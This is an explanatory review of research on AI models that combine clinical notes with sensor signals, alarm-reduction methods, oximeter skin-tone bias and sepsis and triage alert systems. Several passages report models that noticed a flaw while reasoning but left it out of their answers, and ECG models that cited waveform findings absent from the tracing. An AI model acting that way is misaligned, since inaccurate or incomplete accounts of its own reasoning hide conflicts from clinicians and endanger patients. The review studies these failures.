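A second task tested whether distress sounds, such as gasping, change how urgent models judge a case to be. Fourteen models rated 2,400 pairs of clips on a five-level emergency scale. The two clips in each pair had the same words and voice, but only one included distress sounds. Gemini 2.5 Pro rated that clip as more urgent in 48.5% of pairs, equally urgent in 40.7% and less urgent in 10.8%. The newer Gemini 3 Pro gave both clips the same rating in 62.0% of pairs, so a nurse who saw only its rating would usually not learn of the patient's distress.

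### Clinical text against images and test results

Tests of larger models have used X-rays and laboratory results. *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on whether they could tell if a patient had an abnormality from a chest X-ray and accompanying clinical text. On 1,000 cases, half of them normal, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were each right 83% of the time.

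The researchers then replaced the text with that of a patient who had the opposite diagnosis, which is in effect a linkage error. Accuracy fell to 18% for GPT-5 and 17% for Gemini 3 Pro. When they swapped the X-ray instead and kept the original text, both models still gave the original diagnosis in 82% of cases. With the text alone, both had scored 83%, so a model that ignored the X-ray would score about 17% after the text was swapped. Telling the models to prioritize the image made little difference.

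The test somewhat favours text. Software assigned the "correct" diagnoses by reading the original X-ray reports, so the text was bound to be a good guide when it belonged to the right patient. From the image alone, GPT-5 was right only 67% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 68%, so relying on the text was reasonable except when it was wrong. The models also had to answer yes or no, so they could not report a mismatch.

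Models handled text from other dates better. Adding up to five older reports, including a contradictory chest X-ray report and reports on unrelated body parts, lowered GPT-5's accuracy only from 86% to 84%. However, the prompt still contained the correct current text. A misfiled report or a copied sentence is harder to discount because it looks current.

A model can side with a patient's account over objective findings even when the findings are written as text it understands. In *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy*, Shen, Wu and Yu (2026) wrote 40 cases in which the two conflicted. In one, a patient firmly denied drinking although the liver tests pointed to alcohol. GPT-5 made the right diagnosis from a plain version of the case but dropped it after the denial. It reversed 27.3% of its correct judgements in this way, compared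 with 15.0% for Qwen3-Max, 10.3% for Gemini 3 Pro and 5.9% for DeepSeek. These percentages rest on few cases (nine reversals for GPT-5). Extra medical training raised the rate in a smaller Qwen model from 27.3% to 50.0%.

Other studies suggest that models do not always favor text. Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, gave 13 models contradictory passages, one as text and one as a picture of text. The passage a model favored varied with the order of the passages, the model and the dataset, a pattern the researchers call essentially arbitrary. Both passages were words, so the result may not apply to waveforms. If it does, a designer could not correct for the bias simply by giving the sensor more weight.

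Newer models have replaced most of the models tested in these studies and may handle conflicts better. The studies also don't pair a waveform with a nursing note, so they are indirect evidence about the case of the monitor and the pulse.

### Reading an electrocardiogram

A model can notice that a note contradicts an electrocardiogram (ECG) only if it can read the tracing. In *ECG-R1*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared general models with ones trained on ECGs, using 2,381 tracings. GPT-5.1 Instant scored 31.5 out of 100 for diagnostic accuracy and Gemini 3 Pro scored 13.4. None of the general medical models reached 30. The researchers' own model, also called ECG-R1, scored 80.3, although it is built on a language model with only 8 billion parameters. Another language model graded the answers, but four cardiologists who rated a sample of them also put ECG-R1 well ahead of GPT-5.1.

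A correct diagnosis doesn't prove that the model read the tracing. In *How Well Do Multimodal Models Reason on ECG Signals?*, Xu, Haresamudram and colleagues (2026) checked models' explanations by using Claude Opus 4.5 to split each one into separate findings and write a short program to test each finding against the waveform. This check confirmed every finding in only about 15 to 16% of explanations by Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest model overall. In one case, Claude Opus 4.5 correctly diagnosed a heart attack but cited deep waves that weren't in the tracing. Across the models, diagnostic accuracy had almost no relation to whether the findings were real (correlation of 0.18).

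Invented findings are a particular danger for a review trigger because they can hide a disagreement. If a note mentions a heart attack and the model invents ECG waves that would fit one, a clinician would see the tracing and the note in agreement, even though the model had used only the note.

The checker also compares a signal with a text. Applied to existing ECG reports, it confirmed every finding in 66.9% of them. When the researchers reversed key terms, such as changing "elevation" to "depression", that figure fell to 12.4%. If every report the checker did not fully confirm went to human review, it would catch about 88% of the reversed reports but also flag 33% of the originals. If 2% of reports had errors of this kind, only about one in twenty flagged reports would contain one.

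Physicians reviewed a sample of the checker's disagreements with original reports and found that the report was wrong in 17% of them, while 63% came from the tool that marks where each wave begins and ends. The reports came from Gow and colleagues' collection of machine reports, although Xu and colleagues describe them as cardiologists' notes. The result is therefore better evidence about checking a machine's reading than about checking a clinician's.

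### The argument for a separate comparison

The argument has three steps:

1. A single answer that combines several sources can hide a conflict between them.
2. A conflict that does not appear in the output cannot trigger a review.
3. The system should therefore compare the sources before it combines them, or in a separate process alongside.

The evidence for the first step is strong. In the X-ray test, models gave confident answers that followed another patient's text, and in the urgency ratings, distress did not show in the result. Both tests restricted the form of the answer, but models that can write freely also fail to mention problems. *MMPCBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 models 3,146 flawed image-and-text questions on general academic subjects. In some, the text contradicted the image, while others had a missing image or an unclear request. Without a prompt to look for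 errors, the models pointed out the flaw in 33.2% of cases on average. Models that reason before answering often noticed the flaw while reasoning but left it out of the answer.

The second step holds unless something else sends the case to a clinician, and low confidence does so only for some conflicts.

The third step does not necessarily follow, because a designer could instead require the combined model to report every conflict it finds. Whether that is good enough depends on how well models report conflicts.

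### Telling the model to report conflicts

*CliniCAST* directly tests such an instruction, and even the best model missed about a quarter of the mismatches. Better instructions can help a lot, as they did for missing evidence in the charts that Cuturrufo and colleagues edited, but that task used structured records, which language models read much more easily than sound or waveforms.

Training can make a large difference too. *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (2026) describes RAD-LINTER, a language model trained to compare an X-ray report with scores from a separate image model. In a test with 262 consistent and 262 inconsistent items, RAD-LINTER flagged 97.7% of the inconsistent items and 0.6% of the consistent ones. A language model without this training, given the same scores and reports, was right 52.7% of the time, about the same as guessing. A set of fixed rules was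 right 80.5% of the time.

A language model can be a good checker, but telling it to check does not guarantee that it will. RAD-LINTER's result also supports separating checking from diagnosis. It only decides whether a report fits the image model's scores, without looking at the X-ray or making a diagnosis. If the scores are wrong, the comparison will be wrong too, so a hospital would have to test both the image model and RAD-LINTER.

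For the patient whose pulse is 48 in the note and 140 on the monitor, a simple rule that compares the two heart rates is enough. A language model is used only to extract the pulse and its time from the note. The combined model may still write the assessment, but the flag no longer depends on which source that model follows. Khan and Siddique also run their ECG screen before fusion, although it compares two texts.

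This design catches only the conflicts its designers anticipated. A general model might detect others, such as a note that a patient "looks grey" beside a normal oxygen reading, so it is worth also asking the combined model to list conflicts in a separate field before it gives an assessment. The hospital should test that field on records where the sensor and note agree as well as on records where they conflict. Otherwise, the hospital could mistake a model that flags almost everything for one that detects conflicts well.

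## Checking whether the sensor is right

The pulse of 48 in the note conflicts with the 140 on the monitor, but the conflict doesn't show which number is wrong. Monitors are sometimes wrong. For *The PhysioNet/Computing in Cardiology Challenge 2015*, a research competition, Clifford, Silva and colleagues (2015) collected 1,250 alarms for life-threatening heart rhythms, and 801 (64%) were false. Before a system sends a conflict to a clinician, it can compare the suspect signal with the patient's other signals, which takes no staff time.

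### Testing one signal with another

A heartbeat normally produces both an electrical signal on the ECG and a pressure wave. A catheter in an artery records this wave as an arterial pressure trace, and a pulse oximeter picks up a similar wave in the finger. If the heart stops (asystole), all three traces go flat. If an electrode falls off, the ECG may go flat while the pressure and pulse waves continue. A regular pulse during a flat ECG is therefore strong evidence of a false asystole alarm.

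The organizers gave competitors a sample program based on this idea. It rates the quality of the pressure trace, or of the pulse trace if there is no pressure trace. It silences the alarm if the quality is at least 0.9 out of 1 and the heart rate from that trace contradicts the alarm. Clifford, Silva and colleagues (2015) point out on the challenge's web page, *Reducing False Arrhythmia Alarms in the ICU*, that a stopped heart (asystole) produces no regular pulse, so the program rates the trace as poor, just as it would if the sensor had come loose. A poor trace therefore must not count as evidence against an asystole alarm.

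A stricter rule sounds an alarm only if both the ECG and the pulse trace support it. *IoMT-SecAlarmBench* (2026) reports that this rule cut the share of false asystole alarms that still sounded from 52% to 4.5%. But it also cut the share of true asystole alarms caught from 88% to 65%, and the share of true alarms for very fast heart rates from 82% to 20%. It is safer to silence an alarm only when a good second signal contradicts it.

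### The 2015 challenge

The recordings came from intensive care units in four hospitals in the United States and Europe. Each covered the five minutes before an alarm and included two ECG leads and at least one pressure or pulse trace. At least two experts reviewed each alarm, and the organizers kept only those on which a two-thirds majority agreed. They released 750 recordings for training and withheld 500 for testing.

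| Alarm | What should trigger it | Alarms | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asystole | No heartbeat for 4 seconds | 222 | 190 (86%) |
| Extreme bradycardia | Heart rate below 40 | 154 | 83 (54%) |
| Extreme tachycardia | Heart rate above 140 | 212 | 13 (6%) |
| Ventricular tachycardia | Five or more beats from the lower chambers at over 100 a minute | 564 | 429 (76%) |
| Ventricular flutter or fibrillation | A rapid, oscillating waveform for 4 seconds | 98 | 86 (88%) |

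These rates may not match a particular hospital's, but the differences between alarm types are large. Alarms for a very fast heart rate were nearly always true, so a designer shouldn't assume that a monitor showing 140 is wrong, even though a conflicting note makes an error more likely.

The score penalized a program heavily for silencing a true alarm:

score = 100 × (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + 5FN).

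TP is the number of true alarms kept, TN the number of false alarms silenced, FP the number of false alarms kept and FN the number of true alarms silenced. The test set had 157 true and 343 false alarms, so a program would score 31 by keeping every alarm and 30 by silencing every alarm.

The sample program scored 45. The best real-time entry, by Plesinger and colleagues, scored 81.4. It silenced 88% of false alarms but also 8% of the 157 true ones, or about 13. In a separate event, programs could also use the 30 seconds after the alarm. The winner, by Fallet and colleagues, silenced 80% of false alarms and only 1% of true ones. Thirty seconds is a long delay for a cardiac arrest alarm, but it matters little when comparing sensor data with a note written an hour ago.

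### Progress since 2015

Ventricular tachycardia was the hardest alarm for the top entrants to classify, and a later public dataset, VTaC, covers only that type. It has 5,037 alarms from three US hospitals, 71% of them false. The best system published with the dataset scored 80.1 on the same formula. *Physics-Informed Deep Learning for False Ventricular Tachycardia Alarm Reduction in the ICU* (Papastathopoulos-Katsaros, Stavrianidi and Liu, 2026) reports a score of 85.1, using only the ten seconds before each alarm. The paper's published rates imply that its system silences about 87% of false alarms and 4% of true ones. These scores are not comparable with those from 2015, which covered five alarm types.

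Movement or a loose electrode can produce ECG patterns that look like ventricular tachycardia, but these artefacts have no matching effect on blood pressure. During training, the network therefore also had to reproduce the patient's pressure wave through a simple physical model of blood flow. The researchers credit the physical model for most of the improvement. However, an ordinary reconstruction without the physical model scored 84.2, and the 0.9-point gap is smaller than the typical variation between training runs.

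They also tested what happens when a second signal fails. Removing the pressure trace lowered the score by 1.3 points, while replacing it with random noise lowered it by 5.0. For the pulse trace, the losses were 4.9 and 6.4 points. These figures come from a single training run, but they suggest that a system should drop a bad signal instead of using it.

In *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms*, Syed and Yasaei (2026) describe a program that can defer an alarm for review instead of keeping or silencing it. They chose the threshold for silencing so that, with 95% confidence, at most 5% of silenced alarms would be true alarms. On the VTaC test set, the program silenced 74.8% of false alarms and about two of the 137 true alarms (1.5%). The test used stored recordings, so it doesn't show how clinicians would handle the deferred alarms.

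Syed and Yasaei expected a signal-quality score to make silencing safer. They trained one and allowed the program to silence an alarm only if the score was high enough, but this did not improve the results. The score did detect damage. When they added a slow drift to the ECG, it fell by 0.317, while the estimated probability of a true alarm changed by only 0.003. The score may not have helped because such damage was rare in the data, or because the score detects the artificial damage used in training instead of the conditions that lead to wrong predictions.

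Having a second signal mattered more. In a larger analysis of the same dataset, 7.5% of the silenced alarms were real when there was no usable pulse or pressure trace, compared with 2.9% when all the signals were present. The 5% limit applies to the average over all alarms, so the rate for alarms without a second signal can exceed it. A hospital could keep every alarm that can't be checked against a second signal.

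### Breathing as a tiebreaker

A third signal might resolve a disagreement between two others. Adewumi, Oladunni and colleagues (2026) tested this in *CFD-Guided Detection of Concept Drift in Multimodal Physiologic Signals*, using a trust hierarchy to determine whether a change in a patient's signals should change a model's prediction. The ECG is the main signal, the pulse trace is a check on it, and breathing is the tiebreaker when they disagree.

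The main test used 35,000 cases, which the researchers made by altering 5,035 short windows from 53 recordings. The type of alteration determined the correct answer, and no clinician judged the cases. Added noise or a drifting baseline counted as benign, while a simulated heart attack pattern, atrial fibrillation or loss of pulse counted as serious.

For each signal, the program compares the encodings of the original and altered windows. It calls the change benign if

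*δ* ≤ *κ*Δ*E* and *δ* < *γ*.

*δ* is how far the encoding moved, Δ*E* is the relative change in the signal's energy, *κ* is a constant, and *γ* is the classifier's margin, which measures how clear its original decision was. A benign change should therefore move the encoding only in proportion to the change in the signal's energy, and by less than the margin.

The hierarchy has three levels:

1. If the ECG and pulse trace give the same answer, the system accepts it.
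2. If they disagree, normal breathing means that the change is benign and abnormal breathing means that it is serious.
3. If they disagree and the breathing signal is too poor to use, the system flags the case as uncertain.

The ECG and pulse trace disagreed in 14,348 cases (41%), and breathing gave the right answer in 51.3% of these, barely better than chance. The paper's breakdown shows that the pulse trace was wrong in 5,037 of the disagreements. There were only two possible answers, so it must have been right in the other 9,311 (65%). Always following the pulse trace would therefore have worked better than using breathing or following the ECG, the hierarchy's main signal, which was right in only 35% of the disagreements.

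The breakdown also suggests why breathing was such a poor tiebreaker. The breathing check corrected 95.4% of the cases where the pulse trace had missed a serious change, but only 6.0% of those where the pulse trace had wrongly indicated one. In both groups, it therefore classified about 95% of the changes as serious, whether or not they were.

No case in this test reached the third level. The system gave a definite answer for every disagreement and was wrong in nearly half. Adewumi and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their fixed rule.

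In a second test, on 1,250 segments from MIMIC-III, the breathing data were right in 75.9% of 626 disagreements, and some cases did reach the third level. But using the full hierarchy lowered overall accuracy from 95.6% to 87.0%, and the ECG alone was 97.0% accurate. Neither test measured what a clinician would have done with a flagged case.

The 41% disagreement rate depends on the alterations the researchers chose, so it does not predict how often real signals would conflict. The weakness of breathing as a tiebreaker is more useful for a designer to know. An arterial pressure wave is direct evidence of whether the heart is beating, but normal breathing is weak evidence of whether a change in an ECG is noise. The system should send the conflict to a person unless a third signal measures the disputed fact.

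### Pulse oximeters and skin tone

Some sensor errors don't make the signal look bad. Melanin, for example, absorbs some of the light that a pulse oximeter uses to estimate oxygen saturation. In *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026) tested five fingertip oximeters that England's health service had supplied for home use. They compared 11,018 readings from 903 intensive care patients against arterial blood samples and measured skin tone with an instrument.

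At the same true oxygen saturation, oximeter readings averaged 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher in patients with darker skin than in those with lighter skin. This small difference had a large effect near the thresholds for seeking help. When the true saturation was 92% or lower, the oximeters read above 94% in, depending on the device, 7.6% to 62.2% of measurements for darker skin and 1.2% to 26.9% for lighter skin. Each device missed low oxygen 2.3 to 7.1 times as often in patients with darker skin. False alarms for low oxygen were more common in patients with lighter skin.

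All five devices in the English study read too high at low saturations and too low at high ones, so oximeters do not always overestimate oxygen in darker skin. EquiOx, a study of intensive care patients in San Francisco, found that oximeters often read below the true value, but less so in darker skin, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Evaluating Pulse Oximeter Bias Across a Range of Skin Pigment* (2025). The devices in the English study were cheap home models, so its exact figures may not apply to hospital monitors.

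A second signal can reveal this bias across a group of patients. *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) describes a study that used airflow to identify disturbed breathing during sleep. The share of these events in which measured oxygen fell enough to meet a standard criterion was about 20% lower in Black participants than in white participants. Scoring based on heart rate showed no comparable difference, which suggests that the gap came from the oxygen measurement.

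Better devices may reduce the problem. *Laser-based pulse oximetry eliminates pigmentation effects on oxygen saturation measurements*, a small study of a prototype, found almost no difference by skin tone. The root mean square error, the usual accuracy figure, is little help in judging products already on sale. Martin and colleagues found that it barely reflected the difference in missed cases, because random error dominates it. Pennic (2026), in *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor*, reports that a new Philips sensor has an error of 1.6% "across diverse skin tones". This figure alone doesn't show whether the sensor misses low oxygen equally often in all patients.

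Suppose a nurse writes "increasingly breathless" while the oximeter reads 95%. Both can be right, because people can be breathless with normal oxygen. But if the true saturation is 91%, a rule that gives priority to the sensor will dismiss a correct warning. With the worst of the five devices, about 62 of 100 readings at saturations this low would look reassuring in patients with darker skin, compared with 27 in patients with lighter skin, so the rule would fail patients with darker skin more than twice as often. A second oximeter may share the same bias, so the reviewer should examine the patient and, if doubt remains, take an arterial blood sample.

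### What a quality check can settle before the note is compared

A signal-quality check can remove many conflicts caused by loose electrodes, movement, electrical interference and disconnected sensors that store a zero. If the ECG display shows a heart rate of 140 but a clean pulse trace shows 48, the system should inspect the ECG waveform before it flags a conflict with the nurse's note. If the waveform is clearly an artefact, the system can discard the 140, which removes the conflict. But if the patient has atrial fibrillation, both numbers may be correct, so the system should not discard the higher one just because the two differ.

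If the ECG and pulse trace both show a heart rate of 140, an ECG artefact is unlikely. The other explanations for the conflict with the notes remain. For example, the monitor may be assigned to the wrong patient, in which case the two signals would still agree with each other.

A clean signal can also lead to a wrong conclusion. *SL-S4Wave* (2026) gives an example of a monitor mistaking atrial fibrillation for ventricular tachycardia. The trace showed a real rhythm, so a check for noise would not have caught the mistake. The same check can miss an oximeter's skin-tone bias, because the pulse wave may look normal.

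The check can also fail because the patient is very ill, since poor circulation weakens the pulse trace in the finger. When a reading fails the check, the system should treat it as missing and display it that way on the screen. It should not discard the note along with the reading. If the note describes breathlessness and the oximeter has no usable signal, someone still needs to go to the bedside.

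## Alerting systems that read the record before calling a clinician

When a believable reading conflicts with the notes, a system can either call a clinician or withhold the alert. COMPOSER-LLM, a system from the University of California San Diego, alerts clinicians to sepsis, which is life-threatening organ damage caused by the body's response to an infection. It may cancel an alert if the measurements suggest that a patient is developing sepsis but the notes contain no suspicion of infection. A disagreement trigger would call a clinician in the same situation.

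### A sepsis score and a second look at the notes

Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025), in *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, describe a system with two stages. The first is COMPOSER, an older neural network that reads vital signs, laboratory results, medicines, age, sex and existing illnesses. Every hour it gives each patient a score between 0 and 1 for the risk that sepsis will begin within four hours. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"*, designed it to return "indeterminate" for unfamiliar cases, including those with erroneous data. The score determines what happens next:

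- Above 0.75, the system alerts a nurse whatever the notes contain.
- Between 0.5 and 0.75, a language model searches the notes before the system decides.
- Below 0.5, there is no alert.

The middle band works like selective prediction, except that the uncertain cases go to another program instead of a clinician.

The language model is Mixtral 8x7B, an open model that runs inside the hospital's cloud system. It checks the notes for about 50 signs, such as fever, low urine output and suspicion of bacterial infection. For each sign, the program retrieves the five most relevant passages from all the notes since admission and prompts the model for a yes or no with a short reason. It prompts the model three times and keeps the majority answer.

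*Supplementary Material for COMPOSER-LLM* shows the model's answers for one patient. The model marked a blood pressure of 73/40 as low and a temperature of 36.9 °C as normal. It answered yes to suspicion of bacterial infection because the notes mentioned a suspected urinary infection and a raised white cell count. It answered no to a positive blood culture because the notes didn't mention one. The system therefore doesn't distinguish a negative finding from a missing one.

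The signs then go into a calculation for 19 conditions: severe sepsis and 18 others that can resemble it, such as heart failure, internal bleeding and pancreatitis. For a condition *D* and signs *s*₁ to *s*ₘ,

P(*D* | signs) = P(*D*) × P(*s*₁ | *D*) × … × P(*s*ₘ | *D*) / P(signs).

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the signs occur independently in patients with the same condition, which is rarely strictly true. The system ranks the 19 conditions and sends an alert if severe sepsis is among the top five and the model also found a suspicion of bacterial infection. When the researchers replaced this procedure with a direct question about whether the patient had sepsis, sensitivity fell to 34%.

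### Fewer false alarms, with some help from the scoring

The researchers tested the system on past records from late 2023 and then on live data from two emergency departments in May and June 2024. The version without notes sends an alert at a score of 0.6.

| Test | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value | False alarms per patient-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past records, without notes | 72.9% | 22.6% | 0.037 |
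| Past records, with notes | 72.1% | 52.9% | 0.0087 |
| Live data, without notes | 70.8% | 25.1% | 0.034 |
| Live data, with notes | 70.8% | 58.2% | 0.0086 |

On a 20-bed unit, the reduction seen in past records would mean about four false alarms a day instead of 18. The live results are similar, which is encouraging because notes are often unfinished when a system has to read them. But the live test ran in silent mode, so staff never saw the alerts, and the study did not measure outcomes.

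The improvement probably looks larger than it was because the researchers scored alerts unevenly. They counted an alert as correct if severe sepsis ranked anywhere in the top five for a patient with sepsis, but counted a false alarm only if it ranked first for a patient without sepsis. If severe sepsis ranked third for a patient who did not have it, a nurse could receive an alert that the study did not count as false.

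The researchers also tested a simpler version that estimates only the likelihood of sepsis and does no ranking, so this rule could not have helped it. Its positive predictive value was 31.9% on past records and 36.3% on live data, with about 0.02 false alarms per patient-hour. These results give a more cautious estimate of what the notes add, although the simpler version may also be worse at using them.

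The study included only patients with at least one score above 0.5. It left out anyone who developed sepsis without reaching that score, so sensitivity across the whole department would be lower. The study also made predictions only once a suitable note existed, so its results don't include any delay in getting one. A patient with a score of 0.7 and no note would have to wait for someone to write it.

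Two physician co-authors reviewed 50 of the false alarms and agreed that 31 of the patients (62%) had a suspected bacterial infection at the time. Springer Nature Communities' *COMPOSER-LLM* argues that this raises the "effective" positive predictive value above 80%. That figure treats suspected infection, rather than sepsis, as the target. It is also partly circular, because in the uncertain band the system sends an alert only if it has already found a suspected infection in the notes.

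### After the hospital switched it on

Staff began to see the alerts in August 2024. *Integrating a Large Language Model Into Sepsis Predictive Tool Improves Clinical Acceptance* (2026), a conference abstract, compares the next eight months with the 20 months before, when the same two departments used COMPOSER without notes. Clinicians answered "no infection suspected" to 25 to 30% of alerts before the change and 18 to 22% after it, a larger fall than the researchers' model of earlier trends predicted.

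However, alerts rose from about 127 a month before the change to about 247 a month after it, based on the abstract's totals of 2,539 and 1,978. Clinicians therefore answered "no infection suspected" more often, roughly 50 times a month compared with 35 before, even though that answer made up a smaller share of alerts. The abstract doesn't explain why alerts increased. The lower starting threshold of 0.5, busier departments or a change in how the hospital counted alerts may have contributed.

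Better agreement may also mean that clinicians learn less from the alerts. In the uncertain band, an alert now usually comes after someone has raised the possibility of infection in a note, so the clinician is likely to agree with the alert.

Clinicians did respond to these alerts, but the evidence that patients benefited is weak. The median time to antibiotics fell from 140 to 112 minutes, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the abstract gives no figures for deaths. Shashikumar and colleagues cite an earlier study at the same hospital that linked COMPOSER to a 17% relative fall in sepsis deaths, but that version did not read notes, so the result can't be attributed to the use of notes.

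### How many real cases the notes silence

Sensitivity barely changed when the researchers added the notes, which might suggest that cancelling alerts cost nothing. The supplement shows otherwise. It reports results on the same past records for several versions of the uncertain band:

| Scores for which the notes decide | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| None (alert at 0.6) | 72.9% | 22.6% |
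| 0.5 to 0.6 | 82.5% | 24.9% |
| 0.5 to 0.65 | 78.4% | 30.6% |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 73.9% | 38.4% |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 72.1% | 52.9% |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 65.1% | 64.5% |

With a band from 0.5 to 0.6, the notes can only add alerts, because the old system sent none below 0.6, and they raise sensitivity by almost ten percentage points. Widening the band to 0.75 lets the notes cancel alerts that the old system would have sent, and sensitivity drops by about ten points. The final system finds about as many patients with sepsis as the old one, but not all the same patients.

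By these figures, for every 100 patients with sepsis, the narrow band produces about 331 alerts, of which 82 or 83 are correct. The wider band, up to 0.75, produces about 136, of which 72 are correct. Widening the band therefore removes about 195 alerts, about ten of which were for patients with sepsis.

A disagreement trigger would send those 195 cases to a clinician, who would find one patient with sepsis in about every 19 reviews, compared with one in about every two for the remaining alerts. The true gap may be smaller, because the uneven scoring rule could leave out some alerts that would still reach a nurse. Even so, sending every conflict to staff would restore much of the workload that the language model was meant to remove.

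### One patient under both designs

Suppose a man arrives at the emergency department after two days of vomiting. At 10:00 a doctor writes "Dehydrated, gastroenteritis. No sign of bacterial infection." At 11:00 his blood pressure is 88/50, his heart rate is 118 and his sepsis score is 0.68.

COMPOSER-LLM searches the notes because the score is in the uncertain band. The model finds dehydration but no suspicion of bacterial infection, so the system sends no alert. A disagreement trigger would call a nurse because the score suggests sepsis and the note suggests otherwise. If the man is only dehydrated, COMPOSER-LLM was right not to send a sepsis alert, and the trigger causes an extra nurse visit, though a patient with that blood pressure needs attention anyway.

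Now suppose the department gets busy and nobody writes another note. By 17:00 the man has a temperature of 39.1 °C, a blood pressure of 84/46 and a score of 0.72. COMPOSER-LLM searches all the notes since admission and finds the same sentence from 10:00, so it again sends no alert. It will do the same every hour until someone writes about a possible infection or the score passes 0.75. The older version, which did not use the notes, would have alerted a nurse at a score of 0.6.

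A disagreement trigger would call the nurse, who would find the fever, but only if its time window were wide enough to include the seven-hour-old note. With the 30-minute window from the heart rate example, the program would not compare that note with the current score, so it would find no conflict and, unless the designer had planned for this, would not call. The program should treat a note that old as missing and decide from the score alone whether to call.

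Neither design has to apply to every conflict. A hospital could let a note cancel an alert only if it was written after the measurements changed and explicitly addresses infection. The 10:00 note could then cancel an alert based on readings from 09:45, but not one based on the fever at 17:00. Applied strictly, the rule would also send an alert at 11:00 if the blood pressure had fallen since the doctor wrote the note. The rule would restore some of the 195 cancelled alerts, but the published results don't show how many depended on notes that predated the change or didn't address infection. Shashikumar and colleagues could find out by checking the age and wording of the notes behind each cancelled alert.

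### An agent that looks up the record for each home reading

A newer system leaves more of this judgement to the language model. Kim, Kung and colleagues (2026), in *From Days to Minutes*, tested Sentinel, an agent for patients with chronic illnesses who measure their blood pressure, oxygen saturation or weight at home. It uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and has 21 tools for searching records and handling data.

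For each new reading, the agent retrieved the patient's age and sex, diagnoses, medicines, recent hospital visits and earlier readings. It chose what else to look up, searching the notes for 62% of readings and opening details of phone calls with the patient for 50%. It could see only information from before the reading. It then chose one of four levels: emergency (contact within an hour), urgent (within a day), monitor (review within two weeks) or not an issue.

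One of the paper's examples is close to a conflict between a sensor and a note. A patient's oxygen saturation was 87% during supervised exercise, and the clinician in charge had written that safety parameters were "within acceptable limits". The agent still rated the reading urgent, as did all three clinicians who reviewed it. The reading came during a change between video sessions rather than at peak effort, and the patient's last resting value, two months earlier, was 94%. The researchers chose this example, and they don't report how often readings and notes conflicted or which source the agent followed when they did.

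The main test used 500 readings from 340 patients on one day. Three of six clinicians rated each reading. In 33 cases all three chose different levels, which left 467 with a majority rating. The agent matched the majority exactly in 324 of these (69.4%) and was within one level in 95.9%. Leaving out the three-way splits removes some of the hardest cases, but the clinicians often disagreed on the others too. On average, pairs of clinicians gave the same rating only 59.7% of the time.

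A hospital would care most about which readings lead to a call within a day:

| System | Emergency or urgent readings found, of 104 | False alerts, of 363 other readings |
|---|---|---|
| Sentinel | 92 | 52 |
| Fixed thresholds | 102 | 148 |
| Thresholds based on the patient's own history | 19 | 22 |

Compared with fixed thresholds, the agent removed about two-thirds of the false alerts but missed 12 important readings instead of two. As with COMPOSER-LLM, reading the record made alerts more precise but also silenced some that clinicians wanted. Thresholds based on each patient's history did worst because they treated a patient's consistently abnormal values as normal.

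The majority rating is a weak standard for judging these misses. The clinicians worked from prepared summaries, and their median time per reading ranged from 7 to 28 seconds. A careful review might have changed some of their ratings in either direction.

### The 17 largest disagreements

The agent gave a higher rating than the majority in 105 cases and a lower one in 38. In 17 of the 105, the agent's rating was at least two levels higher, such as "urgent" for a reading that most clinicians called "not an issue". Two physicians rated these 17 again. The paper calls an escalation justified if the physician's rating was at least as high as the agent's, debatable if it fell between the agent's and the majority's, and "true overtriage" if the physician agreed with the original majority.

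| Verdict | Physician 1 | Physician 2 | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justified | 7 | 11 | 11 |
| Debatable | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| True overtriage | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The paper's claim that none of the 17 was true overtriage depends on the physicians' discussion, since each physician had found at least one when working alone. The definition is also generous, because it excludes the six debatable cases even though the physicians' final rating in those cases was lower than the agent's.

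The physicians could not see each other's first ratings, but they could see the agent's full reasoning and the original clinicians' ratings. They therefore knew which rating was the agent's and had read a detailed argument for it, whereas the clinicians had given only a level. A fairer test would hide the source of each rating and give the physicians the same record without the agent's explanation. It would also include some of the 38 cases that the agent rated lower than the majority, because those could include emergencies the agent missed.

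AnsibleHealth, the company that runs Sentinel, paid for the study. Its founder and chief executive conceived the study, designed the system and helped write the paper. All six clinicians who set the majority ratings are authors and list the company as an affiliation. Kim and colleagues call the two physicians who reviewed the 17 cases independent, but don't name them or say whether they worked for the company.

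The verdicts may still be right. In one case, an 87-year-old woman had left hospital the day before, and her weight had risen by at least 5 kg in about two days. Most of the original clinicians saw no issue, but rapid fluid retention is a good reason to call such a patient. The review is reasonable evidence that some of the agent's escalations deserved attention, but poor evidence that none were false.

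The agent ran on stored readings, so no clinician acted on its alerts during the study. As a precaution, readings that a human reviewer rated urgent or emergency went to the care team. The study did not measure whether the agent's ratings would have led to faster treatment, fewer hospital stays or fewer deaths.

### Alert precision across an intensive care stay

A home reading arrives perhaps once a day, but an intensive care system has to decide every hour whether to alert a clinician, without repeating itself. Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested ICUGuardian, a group of language model agents with a shared memory of the patient's condition, treatments and earlier alerts, in *A Proactive Longitudinal Clinical Agent for ICU Monitoring*. They replayed 100 stored stays hour by hour, a total of 317.5 patient-days.

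The researchers withheld free-text notes and discharge diagnoses from ICUGuardian so that its agents could not learn what happened later. The results therefore show how precise a current alerting system can be with structured data, but don't test disagreement between measurements and notes.

| What the alert predicts or detects | Events found | Precision | False alerts per patient-day |
|---|---|---|---|
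| A new need for major treatment, such as a ventilator | 48 of 61 | 22.4% | 0.5 |
| Worsening across several measurements | 125 of 175 | 39.2% | 1.2 |
| One measurement crossing a danger threshold | 201 of 206 | 85.9% | 0.1 |

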